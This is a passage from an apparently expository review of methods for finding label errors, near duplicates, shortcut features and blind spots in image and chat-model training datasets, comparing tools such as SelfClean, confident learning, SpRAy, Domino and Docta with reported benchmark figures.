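Another test of InfEmbed used X-rays for estimating bone age, with a shortcut planted in the training data. Every training image from the mid-puberty class carried a tag, a stripe or a blur, and the test images were unmarked. With each kind of mark, the worst cluster consisted of mid-puberty test images, and about 80% of the training images that most harmed the model's predictions for that cluster carried the mark. But every mid-puberty training image had the mark, so this figure doesn't show whether the mark or something else about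 the class caused the harm. A person would still have to look at the images and work out which feature they share. InfEmbed also can't reveal a shortcut unless it causes errors on the test images, and an ordinary test set may have no such errors.

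## Which method finds the most errors in real datasets?

The best method depends on the type of error. Distances between representations are very good at finding near duplicates. For label errors, SelfClean's distance score usually beats confident learning, but on the hardest natural errors neither does much better than guessing. These poor results may be partly due to the tests, because even experts often disagree about which labels are wrong.

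### SelfClean and its rivals on known errors

Gröger and colleagues compared SelfClean with confident learning and FastDup, a tool for cleaning image datasets. They tested the methods on label errors that people had already confirmed in ImageNet and Food-101N, and on errors they planted in 5% of the labels in three other datasets. The scores are average precision, so random guessing would score about the fraction of labels that are wrong.

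| Dataset | Share of wrong labels | Confident learning | FastDup | SelfClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, known errors | 4.4% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 8.7% |
| Food-101N, known errors | 18.5% | 25.2% | 30.7% | 47.8% |
| STL-10, planted errors | 5% | 41.6% | 20.5% | 54.2% |
| X-rays of body parts, planted errors | 5% | 79.0% | 38.9% | 88.1% |
| DDI skin photographs, planted errors | 5% | 11.0% | 8.6% | 13.5% |

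The paper's main text gives SelfClean's result on ImageNet as 8.4% instead of 8.7%. It also describes SelfClean's scores on known errors as almost double those of other approaches. That is true of confident learning on both datasets, but FastDup scored higher than confident learning on Food-101N, and SelfClean's score was only about 1.6 times FastDup's.

SelfClean did far better on the planted errors in STL-10 and the X-rays than on the known errors in ImageNet. But planted errors aren't always easy to find, as the scores on DDI show.

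In this comparison, confident learning ranked the known errors in ImageNet no better than chance. This is odd because those errors come from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, where confident learning had flagged every one of them. A different classifier may explain the change.

The list of known errors is also incomplete. People confirmed 54% of the flagged images as errors, but only 4.4% of the labels in this test counted as wrong. The test therefore probably covered all 50,000 images and treated the unchecked ones as correct. If so, it penalized methods for finding errors the original search missed.

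SelfClean also used its own encoder, while confident learning and FastDup used one trained with labels on ImageNet. The planted errors allow a fairer comparison, because Gröger and colleagues also ran SelfClean with the ImageNet encoder. With the same encoder, SelfClean's distance score had a large advantage over confident learning on only one of the three datasets, STL-10, where it scored 78% compared with 42%. The two methods scored nearly the same on DDI. On the X-rays, SelfClean scored higher when 5% of the labels were wrong (85% compared with 79%) but lower when 10% were wrong (82% compared with 85%).

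Gröger and colleagues estimated how many checks each of these rankings saves an auditor. They planted all three kinds of fault in STL-10 and counted the checks needed to find a given share of the label errors. Averaged over all shares, confident learning needed 33% as many checks as a search in random order, FastDup 24% and SelfClean 21%. With the ImageNet encoder, SelfClean needed 5%.

### How CleanPatrick counted natural faults

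The same group later built CleanPatrick to test methods on naturally occurring faults in a dataset that people had checked directly. It uses the 16,577 skin photographs in Fitzpatrick17k, with 114 diagnoses taken from their captions. Gröger and colleagues collected 496,377 yes-or-no judgments from 933 medical crowd workers, who competed for small cash prizes in an app. The workers judged separately whether a picture belonged in a dataset of skin conditions, whether two pictures were near duplicates, and whether a diagnosis was clearly wrong. Each item received about ten judgments on average.

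A simple majority would give a careless worker as much say as a skilled one. The researchers instead used a model that estimates each worker's ability c and a value b for each item. The chance that the worker answers "yes, this is a fault" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−cb))

A positive b means the item is faulty, a negative b means it is sound, and a value near zero means it is hard to judge. For an obvious fault with b = 2, a worker with ability 1 says yes 88% of the time. A worker with ability 0 is guessing, and one with ability −1 says yes only 12% of the time, so their "no" is evidence of a fault. The model fits all the abilities and b values together, then gives the probability that each b is positive.

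Three experienced dermatologists judged 400 items for each kind of fault, and the researchers used their answers to set cut-offs for that probability of between 0.72 and 0.77. With these cut-offs, 4% of the images counted as off-topic, 21% as near duplicates and 32% as having label errors.

The dermatologists' agreement was 0.91 for near duplicates, 0.60 for off-topic images and 0.42 for label errors. Researchers often require 0.667 before treating judgments as reliable. The crowd agreed with the majority of dermatologists on 96% of items for near duplicates and off-topic images, and on 67% for label errors.

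### Results for each kind of fault

Gröger and colleagues then ran existing methods on the benchmark. The scores below are AUROC.

| Fault | SelfClean | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Near duplicates | 92% | 49% to 51% for two methods that compare pixels |
| Off-topic images | 67% | 76% to 77% for the best classical outlier detectors |
| Label errors | 58% | 48% for confident learning, 55% for BHN |

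SelfClean's first 1,000 suspected near duplicates were all real. Its average precision on CleanPatrick was 88%, far higher than on the X-rays with planted copies. But CleanPatrick is an easier test because it scores only the pairs that people judged, not every possible pair.

SelfClean found more off-topic images than Isolation Forest at first, but Isolation Forest overtook it as more images were checked. Isolation Forest looks for examples that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. Its first 100 suspects included 39 off-topic images, compared with 52 for SelfClean. After 500 checks, Isolation Forest had found 113 and SelfClean 105, and after 1,000 the counts were 181 and 131.

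All of the methods would have saved an auditor almost no time in finding label errors. At most 35 of the first 100 images that each method flagged were mislabeled, compared with about 32 of 100 images picked at random. SelfClean did best, followed by BHN, which learns from a small set of labels that people have already checked.

### Did the benchmark favour SelfClean?

The same researchers built the benchmark and SelfClean, and some of their choices could have helped SelfClean. The 137 million pairs of photographs were too many to check for duplicates, so crowd workers saw each image beside its nearest neighbour, according to an encoder trained without labels on ImageNet. After each round, they compared the confirmed duplicates with their next closest candidates, until a round produced no new ones. The workers may never have seen duplicates that this encoder placed far apart, and SelfClean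 might have missed the same ones.

To check for this bias, Gröger and colleagues measured similarity in three other ways, using the two pixel methods and an encoder trained with labels on ImageNet. For each, they took the 5,000 closest pairs that the original search had not retrieved and showed a random 150 to three experts. The experts found no duplicates among the 300 pairs from the pixel methods, but 26 among the 150 from the other encoder. Seventeen of these were missing from the benchmark, which suggests that several hundred more are missing.

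SelfClean placed 13 of the 17 added pairs among its first 5,000 suspects, compared with six and three for the two pixel methods, so its advantage over comparing pixels looks real. Adding the pairs barely changed SelfClean's AUROC, but that is weaker evidence because so few pairs among thousands could hardly have changed it. The benchmark included no other duplicate detectors, so it doesn't show whether SelfClean's own encoder finds more duplicates than an ordinary one would.

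The comparison on label errors has the same problem as the earlier one on ImageNet. SelfClean learned its representations from the skin photographs, while confident learning used an encoder trained on ImageNet with a simple classifier on top. Gröger and colleagues report that changing the classifier made no significant difference, but confident learning might have done better with a network trained fully on skin diseases.

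### How many of the labels are really wrong?

SelfClean's automatic mode flagged only 103 labels in Fitzpatrick17k, or 0.6%, while the crowd judged 32% to be wrong. These figures measure different things because the automatic mode flags only labels with extreme distance scores, so it misses any wrong label whose neighbours look ordinary.

The crowd's figure is probably too high. Dermatologists checked a sample of 400 labels, and a majority judged only 33 of them, or 8%, to be clearly wrong. If that sample is typical of the dataset, the crowd would have marked about 130 of the 400 as wrong, so the dermatologists confirmed at most a quarter of those. Accepting every label would have matched the dermatologists' judgment on 92% of the images, compared with 67% for the crowd. In the earlier SelfClean study, medical experts also found a lower error rate than the crowd, rejecting the labels of 12%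 of 50 randomly chosen images from the same collection.

Adjusting the cut-off doesn't remove the difference. When Gröger and colleagues repeatedly resampled the three dermatologists and recalculated the cut-off, the number of label errors ranged from about 5,300 to 6,500, or 32% to 39% of the images.

If many of the labels the crowd marked as errors are actually correct, CleanPatrick penalizes methods for ranking them as unlikely errors. This could explain why SelfClean looked much better in the earlier study, where experts confirmed 54% of its first 50 suspected label errors in this collection. It would also explain why SelfClean's average precision was twice the share of errors under the dermatologists' verdicts (17% vs. 8%), but only 1.2 times the share under the crowd's (39% vs. 32%).

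The dermatologists' verdicts also narrow the gap between SelfClean and confident learning. On the 400 images, SelfClean had an AUROC of 55.8% and confident learning had 55.2%. SelfClean stayed ahead when the researchers left out any one of the three dermatologists, but the scores are very uncertain because the sample contained only 33 errors. Resampling both the dermatologists and the images gave ranges of 44% to 67% for SelfClean and 42% to 62% for confident learning. SelfClean still had the higher average precision, 17% against 10%, so its lead may be limited to the most obvious errors.

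### A puzzling result on CIFAR-10N

Gröger and colleagues also tested the label-error methods on CIFAR-10N, which adds new human labels to the photographs of CIFAR-10. SelfClean had an AUROC of 61% and an average precision of 13%. Guessing would give an average precision of 9%. NoiseRank, which estimates the probability that each label is wrong, had an AUROC of 57% and an average precision of 11%. Confident learning also did worse than SelfClean.

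These scores are surprisingly low, since Deep k-NN had an AUROC of 98% on human labels for the same photographs. The reason may be that the two tests examined different labels. Gröger and colleagues say that CIFAR-10N treats the original labels as faulty and the new labels as the standard. But the original labels are nearly all correct, with an estimated error rate of 0.54% in the test set. Most of the 9% of images where the two sets disagree would then be mistakes by the new annotators, which no method could find by examining the original labels.

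### A comparison that includes influence scores

In *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) reversed the roles of the original labels and the new human labels. They gave each method a single annotator's labels and counted disagreements with the original labels as errors. Their study of more than 200 experiments also included TracIn's self-influence scores, and every method used the same CLIP image encoder.

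They scored the methods by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of all errors that a method flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the planted errors in the table, the researchers replaced 10% of the labels with the wrong class that a trained model rated most likely. The human labels were wrong for 17% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 40% in CIFAR-100. SEMD, the researchers' own method, applies confident learning to a simple classifier built on CLIP's representations.

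| Method | CIFAR-10, planted | CIFAR-10, human | CIFAR-100, planted | CIFAR-100, human | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training on the labels | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.1 |
| SimiFeat (neighbours' labels) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 2 |
| TracIn (self-influence) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 10 |
| Confident learning, whole network trained | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 40 |
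| SEMD | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 2 |

TracIn did best or nearly best in all four tests. But it only ranks examples, so Srikanth and colleagues used confident learning's estimate of the number of errors to decide how many to flag. An auditor using TracIn alone would have to guess that number, and TracIn's F1 fell sharply when the researchers flagged many more or many fewer examples.

On CIFAR-100's human labels, the methods scored similarly. CLIP scored highest without any training on those labels, and the lack of training probably helped, as with RVL-CDIP. CLIP compares each photograph with phrases such as "a photo of a crocodile" and flags the label if another class fits better. The two versions of confident learning came last, and Srikanth and colleagues suggest that SEMD's predictions were too similar to the human annotator's.

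Changing the classifier used for confident learning affected the score even more than changing the method did. With 60% of CIFAR-10's labels changed at random, confident learning scored 0.77 after training the whole network, barely above the 0.75 for flagging every image. SEMD, which leaves the encoder unchanged, scored 0.97. Training the whole network probably let it memorise the wrong labels. A poor result for confident learning may therefore reflect a poor choice of classifier, which is another reason to be cautious about its scores in the SelfClean studies.

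Scores also depend on whether a method uses altered copies of each photograph. SimiFeat checks several randomly altered copies and combines the results by vote. Without this step, its score on CIFAR-10's human labels fell from 0.88 to 0.83, a larger change than the gap between SimiFeat and confident learning. In the table, SEMD also used altered copies, but the other three methods did not. Adding them raised the scores of TracIn and confident learning slightly but cut CLIP's score on CIFAR-100's human labels from 0.78 to 0.58.

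Srikanth and colleagues also used SEMD to clean the training labels of CheXpert, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. They removed the suspect labels, retrained a classifier and tested it on X-rays that radiologists had labeled carefully. With 5% of the training data, cleaning raised AUROC by about 3 points for two conditions, an enlarged heart and partial lung collapse, but lowered it by half a point for fluid in the lungs. With all the data, the changes were small and went in both directions. They chose how many labels to remove for each condition using a separate set of carefully labeled X-rays, which many auditors won't have. They also didn't check how many of the removed labels were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors SEMD found.

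## How do representation maps expose shortcut features?

The methods described so far find wrong labels by looking for a conflict, such as a neighbour with a different label or a classifier that predicts another class. A shortcut feature causes no such conflict. The waterbirds over water have correct labels that match their neighbours' labels, and a classifier that learned from other photographs to detect water would predict the same labels. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* that cross-validation can't reveal a shortcut when the cue is in both the training and test data.

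Label-error methods can make a shortcut worse. The duck photographed in a wood would look like a label error because its neighbours on the map are landbirds. Deleting it would remove one of the few photographs that could train the classifier to rely on the bird rather than the background.

Researchers have tried to get around this by working out which part of each photograph the classifier used and grouping the photographs by that part, or by collecting the classifier's mistakes and looking for groups among them.

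### The same patch with right and wrong labels

Early work on finding hidden cues looked for backdoor attacks, in which someone puts a small mark on training images from several classes and labels them all as one target class. The network then learns to predict that class whenever the mark appears.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) looks for images altered with an attacker's mark, one label at a time. The method takes the activations of the network's last hidden layer, compresses them to fewer dimensions and splits them into two clusters. Altered and ordinary images should separate because the network gives them the same label for different reasons, responding to the mark in the altered images and to features of the target class in the ordinary ones. But *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*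 (2021) notes that the clustering step always produces two clusters, even if nobody has tampered with the data. It also reports that altered and ordinary images separate poorly when the mark is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

Spectral signatures, which Tran and colleagues proposed in 2018, give each image a score instead. For all the images with one label, the method finds the average representation â and the direction v in which the representations vary most. An image with representation a scores

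τ = ((a − â) · v)²

and the highest scores are the most suspicious.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tested whether this score also finds shortcuts. They added the same small grey patch to images in two copies of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In the first copy, they patched 10% of the images and changed their labels to "airplane". In the second, they patched 25% of the airplane images and left the labels unchanged. Spectral signatures found the patched images with an AUROC of 100% in the first copy and about 50%, no better than guessing, in the second.

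The score seems to respond to the wrong labels but not to the patch. A frog labeled "airplane" looks unlike the real airplanes, while an airplane with a patch still looks mostly like them. Both networks were weak, with accuracies of 49% and 47% on ordinary images, so a stronger one might have separated the patched airplanes somewhat better.

### Clustering what the classifier used

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares a classifier's reasons for its predictions. Its method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), starts by making a heatmap for each image that shows how much each pixel contributed to the prediction.

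To make the heatmaps, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the classifier's score for a class and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and R is each neuron's share. If a neuron has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The pixels' final shares add up to the original score.

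SpRAy then works through the images of one class:

1. It computes a heatmap for every image.
2. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. It links each heatmap to the ones most like it and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. It estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of this web of links. Each completely separate group adds one eigenvalue of zero, so a few values near zero followed by a jump suggest that the classifier has several distinct strategies.
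5. A person looks at a few images from each group.

On the resulting map, two photographs are close together if the classifier used the same regions in both, whatever else they show. A t-SNE plot of the groups is optional.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a Fisher vector classifier, an older model that isn't a deep network, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. They found that it used four strategies to recognise horses. One group of heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted a line of text in the corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing it.

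The tag produced two groups because it appeared in different places in portrait and landscape photographs. SpRAy compares heatmaps by position, so a cue whose position varied widely might not form a group.

To check that the classifier relied on the tag, the researchers cut it out of horse photographs, and the classifier's score for "horse" dropped substantially. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Cutting out the tag barely affected a deep network trained on the same photographs, and that network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. An auditor who inspected only the deep network would have missed this fault in the data.

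SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that people had missed when they looked through heatmaps from all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's predictions. This cue came from preparing the data, so nobody could have found it by looking at the original photographs.

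### Searching a thousand ImageNet classes

Reading the eigenvalues by hand works for 20 classes but not for ImageNet's 1,000. Anders and colleagues therefore gave each class a separability score, which is high when the centres of its heatmap clusters are far apart compared with the spread inside each cluster. A person then inspects the classes, starting with the highest-scoring ones.

Several likely shortcuts appeared near the top. Many photographs of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and some photographs of garbage trucks had a watermark in the bottom left corner. Heatmaps for "stole", a kind of shawl, often highlighted the head of the mannequin wearing it. The class "laptop" contained a large cluster of near duplicates, which showed the same computer from the same angle with different patterns on its lid. A search by distance might have found that cluster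 too.

To test the ranking, the researchers looked through the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged by eye which contained a likely shortcut. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of a shortcut. In the other two groups, the score predicted shortcuts about as well as guessing, which the researchers attribute to how few shortcuts those groups contained. They conclude that a high score is an excellent indicator of a shortcut, but that a low score doesn't guarantee a class has none. However, the random classes are the fairest sample of the whole ranking, so the evidence for the score is weaker than the result for the top 20 suggests.

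In a more controlled test, the researchers coloured 20% of the examples of one handwritten digit and trained a network on the data, repeating this for each of the ten digits. The separability score was high for six digits. For five of those six, the network's accuracy fell below 30% when every test digit was coloured, which confirms that it had learned to rely on the colour. The score missed at least one case. The network trained on coloured 8s often mistook other coloured digits for 8s, but its score was close to zero.

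A cluster can also form around a cue that has little effect on accuracy. The researchers pasted some of the suspected ImageNet cues onto every test photograph. The garbage truck watermark had little effect, even though it had formed a clearly separate cluster, but a pattern of puzzle pieces from the class "jigsaw puzzle" made accuracy collapse.

### Splitting one heatmap into several

A heatmap shows which parts of the input influenced a classifier's decision, but it can mix several reasons for that decision together. Chormai and colleagues separate these reasons with disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which works on a hidden layer of the network.

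Suppose a waterbird classifier has a hidden layer with only two activations, one that tracks water and one that tracks webbed feet. For a duck on a lake, the activation vector is a = (3, 1). The classifier's score rises by 2 for each unit of the water activation and by 1 for each unit of the webbed-feet activation, and these rates form a second vector, c = (2, 1). Water then contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the score and webbed feet contribute 1 × 1 = 1, so the prediction depends mainly on the background.

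In a real network, a concept such as water is usually spread over many activations. DRSA looks for groups of directions, each described by a matrix U, and computes the contribution of group k as

Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc)

The method starts from random directions and adjusts them in small steps to make each group contribute very strongly to some photographs, while sharing the total contribution fairly evenly among the groups. For pictures of basketball, four groups tracked the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

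When Chormai and colleagues applied DRSA to the carton photographs, one of the four groups tracked the Chinese watermark. Its contribution separated photographs with the watermark from those without it with an AUROC of 90.9%, compared with 84.2% for the best of four SpRAy clusters. The researchers expect DRSA's advantage to be larger for cues that appear in different places, because DRSA doesn't compare heatmaps by position.

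Researchers already knew about this watermark, so the test shows how well DRSA isolates a known cue, not how often it would reveal a new one. Knowing the group still helped repair the classifier. When the researchers pasted watermarks onto a quarter of the test photographs of similar objects, such as crates and envelopes, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the watermark group's excess contribution from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points without retraining.

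### Grouping the classifier's mistakes

Heatmap methods need access to the inside of the classifier. The second approach can use the classifier's predictions instead, as long as the test data include some examples on which the shortcut fails. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes classifiers that detect a collapsed lung partly from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. These classifiers often fail on patients who don't yet have a drain, who most need a diagnosis. If the test set contains enough of these patients, the classifier's mistakes on them should form a group, known as a blind spot.

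Domino searches for blind spots in three steps. First, it computes CLIP representations of the test images. Second, it groups images that are close together and tend to have the same label and the same prediction. A setting controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to distance. Third, it suggests a description for each cluster by subtracting the average representation of the cluster's most common class from the cluster's own average, then picking the phrase whose CLIP representation best matches the difference. For a cluster of misclassified waterbirds, subtracting the "waterbird" average might leave something close to "forest".

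Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 classifiers, each with a known weakness caused by a rare subgroup, a misleading correlation or wrong labels. Domino found the weakness in 36% of cases, and no earlier method found it in more than 23%. For misleading correlations in ordinary photographs, its first suggestion from thousands of candidate phrases was the right word or a synonym 41% of the time.

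Yet on these correlations, which are the shortcuts, the much simpler method of sorting images by true label and prediction beat Domino's clustering. This makes sense if one shortcut causes most of the errors. When a bird detector relies on the sky, most of its false alarms will be images of empty sky, and an auditor can see that by looking through them.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, look for one bad region at a time in the classifier's own last hidden layer. Each example with representation x gets a weight

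k = max(1 − τ‖x − μ‖², 0)

which is 1 at the centre μ and falls to zero further away. The method moves the centre and changes the width, which depends on τ, to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. A minimum total weight, usually 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, stops it from settling on a few isolated errors. It then reduces the losses in that region and searches for the next one.

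Spotlight's results on Amazon reviews show how looking for shortcut features differs from looking for wrong labels. When a model classified the reviews as positive or negative, the individual reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabeled, such as a four- or five-star review complaining that a CD was a waste of money. By contrast, the first high-loss region held reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative, and the second held long-winded reviews of novels. The third held reviews that mentioned returns and customer service, which the model treated as extremely negative. This third pattern looks like a shortcut, since people also praise good customer service.

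### How many known blind spots do these methods find?

Nobody has a full list of a real classifier's blind spots, so Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, built classifiers with known blind spots. In their test, SpotCheck, a classifier must detect whether an artificial image of coloured shapes contains a square. To create a blind spot, they mislabeled every training image with a certain combination of features, such as a square and a circle. The trained network then got nearly all images with that combination wrong and 99% of the others right.

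A method counted as finding a blind spot if the groups it returned covered at least 80% of it. A group counted only if at least 80% of its images came from that blind spot. The researchers also ran a version of the test with photographs from COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder. Besides Domino and Spotlight, they tested Barlow, which uses a decision tree, and their own method, PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot reduces the classifier's representations to two dimensions with a method related to t-SNE, adds the classifier's confidence as a third number, and clusters the result.

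| Method | Representation it uses | Blind spots found, artificial images | Blind spots found, COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | The inspected classifier's, flattened | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | The inspected classifier's | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP's | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | A separately trained classifier's | 43% | 9% |

In photographs, even the best method missed more than half of the planted blind spots. All methods did worse when a classifier had several blind spots, and many failures came from merging two blind spots into one group. On COCO, the methods found specific blind spots, such as elephants with people, less often than broad ones, such as zebras.

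PlaneSpot's success is some evidence that two-dimensional maps are useful, even though flattening distorts them. Plumb and colleagues also searched flattened maps of several well-known datasets for blind spots that earlier researchers had reported. Several were visible, but many appeared as tiny clusters or odd shapes that standard clustering would probably miss. A person reading the map might find these blind spots more reliably than clustering software, but the researchers did not test this.

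These figures are only indirect evidence about shortcuts. The blind spots came from wrong training labels, so they resemble clustered label errors more than errors caused by a misleading watermark. Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether blind spots made this way differ from natural ones.

### Someone still has to recognise the cue

All of these methods end with a group of images, and a person has to work out what the images have in common and whether it matters. ImageNet's "swimming trunks" class shows why this step is hard to automate. Anders and colleagues found that the two most separate clusters in the class were good pictures of swimming trunks, while the suspicious cluster, which showed men's bare chests, ranked third out of 32.

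Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that if the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the right feature to use and the bird's features would be the shortcut. In the jigsaw puzzle example, Anders and colleagues treat the pattern of interlocking pieces as an unwanted cue, but many people would say that this pattern is what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle.

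Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this step. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs from COCO that contained a particular object, such as a giraffe or a pair of skis. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of the classifier's mistakes. For each group, the students described where they thought the classifier did badly. The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that object overall.

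| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had done better than Domino at recovering planted blind spots in COCO, so a method that scores well on a benchmark may not help people most.

Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the group looked consistent. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted what a student had written, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. This may be because these methods pick out images the classifier gets wrong. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right about 90% of zebras photographed with people. A method that returned only the other 10% would make it look as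 if the classifier always fails on such pictures.

The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different explanations.

Johnson and colleagues don't think this makes the methods useless. Several people could discuss their competing explanations of a group, and software could let them test an idea straight away. The researchers suggest showing people images that contradict their explanation, because most existing tools retrieve images that support it. Some of the students had made a similar request, to see more photographs than the 20 in the group. Automatic descriptions like Domino's might also help, but they were wrong more often than right, and they can only use phrases from a prepared list.

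A harder problem is that a cue can't form a group if the encoder doesn't represent it. In SpotCheck, results for Domino and Barlow, which used an outside encoder, varied more with the features that defined a blind spot than results for the methods that used the inspected classifier. All four methods were less likely to find blind spots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. Domino's advantage over Spotlight on COCO came partly from CLIP, which was probably trained on photographs much like COCO's and nothing like SpotCheck's coloured shapes.

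The classifier's own representations can help expose shortcut features, because a classifier that relies on a cue has to detect it. Eyuboglu and colleagues found support for this. Across all weaknesses in ordinary photographs, outside encoders such as CLIP beat the classifier's own representations by nearly 15 points of precision among the first ten images, but the gap was much smaller for misleading correlations.

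Heatmaps also come from the classifier, but they can still hide a cue that has no particular location, such as colour. Researchers often add the heatmaps for red, green and blue into one, and a coloured 8 might then have the same heatmap as a white one. In their test with coloured digits, Anders and colleagues kept the three heatmaps separate.

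## What have maps found in the data that trains chat models?

Developers turn a language model into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on much smaller datasets. Some contain requests with answers to imitate, and have no labels. Others label each conversation as safe or unsafe. Preference datasets record which of two answers to the same request a person liked better. Developers often train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

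### When is a harmfulness label wrong?

Some labels are plainly wrong. BeaverTails, a set of more than 300,000 short conversations, includes one in which a user asked how to hack Amazon to get free books. The assistant replied that there was no legal way to do it, but the conversation was labeled "unsafe".

Many other cases are unclear, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic. In Civil Comments, a set of about two million online comments, the toxicity score is the share of raters who called a comment toxic. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turned these scores into yes-or-no labels with a cut-off of 30%. With ten raters, one vote can move a comment across the cut-off even if nobody has made a mistake.

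Choices between two answers depend even more on who is choosing. Most raters in the Community Alignment preference dataset preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. A method that compares each choice with choices on similar examples could flag this minority's choices as errors.

### Correcting labels from their neighbours

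Zhu and colleagues looked for errors in eleven sets of labels: seven kinds of label on Civil Comments, such as "toxic" and "threat", and the labels on four sets of conversations with chatbots. Like the neighbour scores for photographs, their method, Docta, relies on the rule that examples close together on the map should have the same true label.

1. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, and the method finds the text's nearest neighbours.
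2. It estimates the error rate from how often neighbours' labels disagree. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, two texts with the same true label will disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so a disagreement rate of 18% points to an error rate of 10%. Raters may mistake safe texts for unsafe ones more often than the reverse, so the method also counts agreement among groups of three to estimate the two rates separately.
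3. It ranks the texts by how little their neighbours' labels support their own, and uses the estimated rates to decide how many to flag.
4. It replaces the flagged labels.

Docta changed between 2.2% and 15.1% of the labels in each set, 6.2% on average. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, to classify the texts, once with the original labels and once with the corrected ones. To avoid favouring either version, they tested both only on examples where the original and corrected labels agreed. The table gives the results for the chatbot conversations.

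| Dataset | Labels changed | Accuracy after training on original labels | Accuracy after training on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 7.0% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| SafeRLHF | 4.5% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1% | 48.0% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

The two datasets with the most changes come from the AI company Anthropic, and many of their errors probably arose when Zhu and colleagues converted the data. Raters for the Harmless data had compared pairs of conversations and picked the more harmful one in each. Zhu and colleagues split up the pairs and labeled the picked conversations "harmful" and the others "harmless". If both conversations in a pair were harmful, the second was mislabeled even though the rater had chosen correctly. The resulting labels were so unreliable that a classifier trained on them did no better than guessing.

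Raters scored whole conversations in the Red-Team data, and Zhu and colleagues gave every exchange in a conversation the same label. In one exchange labeled "harmful", a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. The harm was probably elsewhere in the conversation.

### Were the corrections right?

Zhu and colleagues had people recheck 1,000 of the toxicity labels that Docta had flagged and 1,000 that it hadn't. The checkers found 415 errors among the flagged labels and 189 among the others. The paper concludes that the method detects 69% of errors, because 415 of the 604 errors were in flagged labels. But half of the sample was flagged, compared with 4.8% of the whole dataset. Scaling both groups to their true sizes suggests that about 20% of all the toxicity labels are wrong, and that Docta found only a tenth of the errors.

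The same check suggests that automatic correction can add more errors than it removes. A toxicity label has only two values, so changing all 1,000 flagged labels would have fixed 415 and introduced errors in 585. Most of the suggested changes were from "non-toxic" to "toxic", and the checkers agreed with only 38% of those, compared with 75% of the changes in the other direction.

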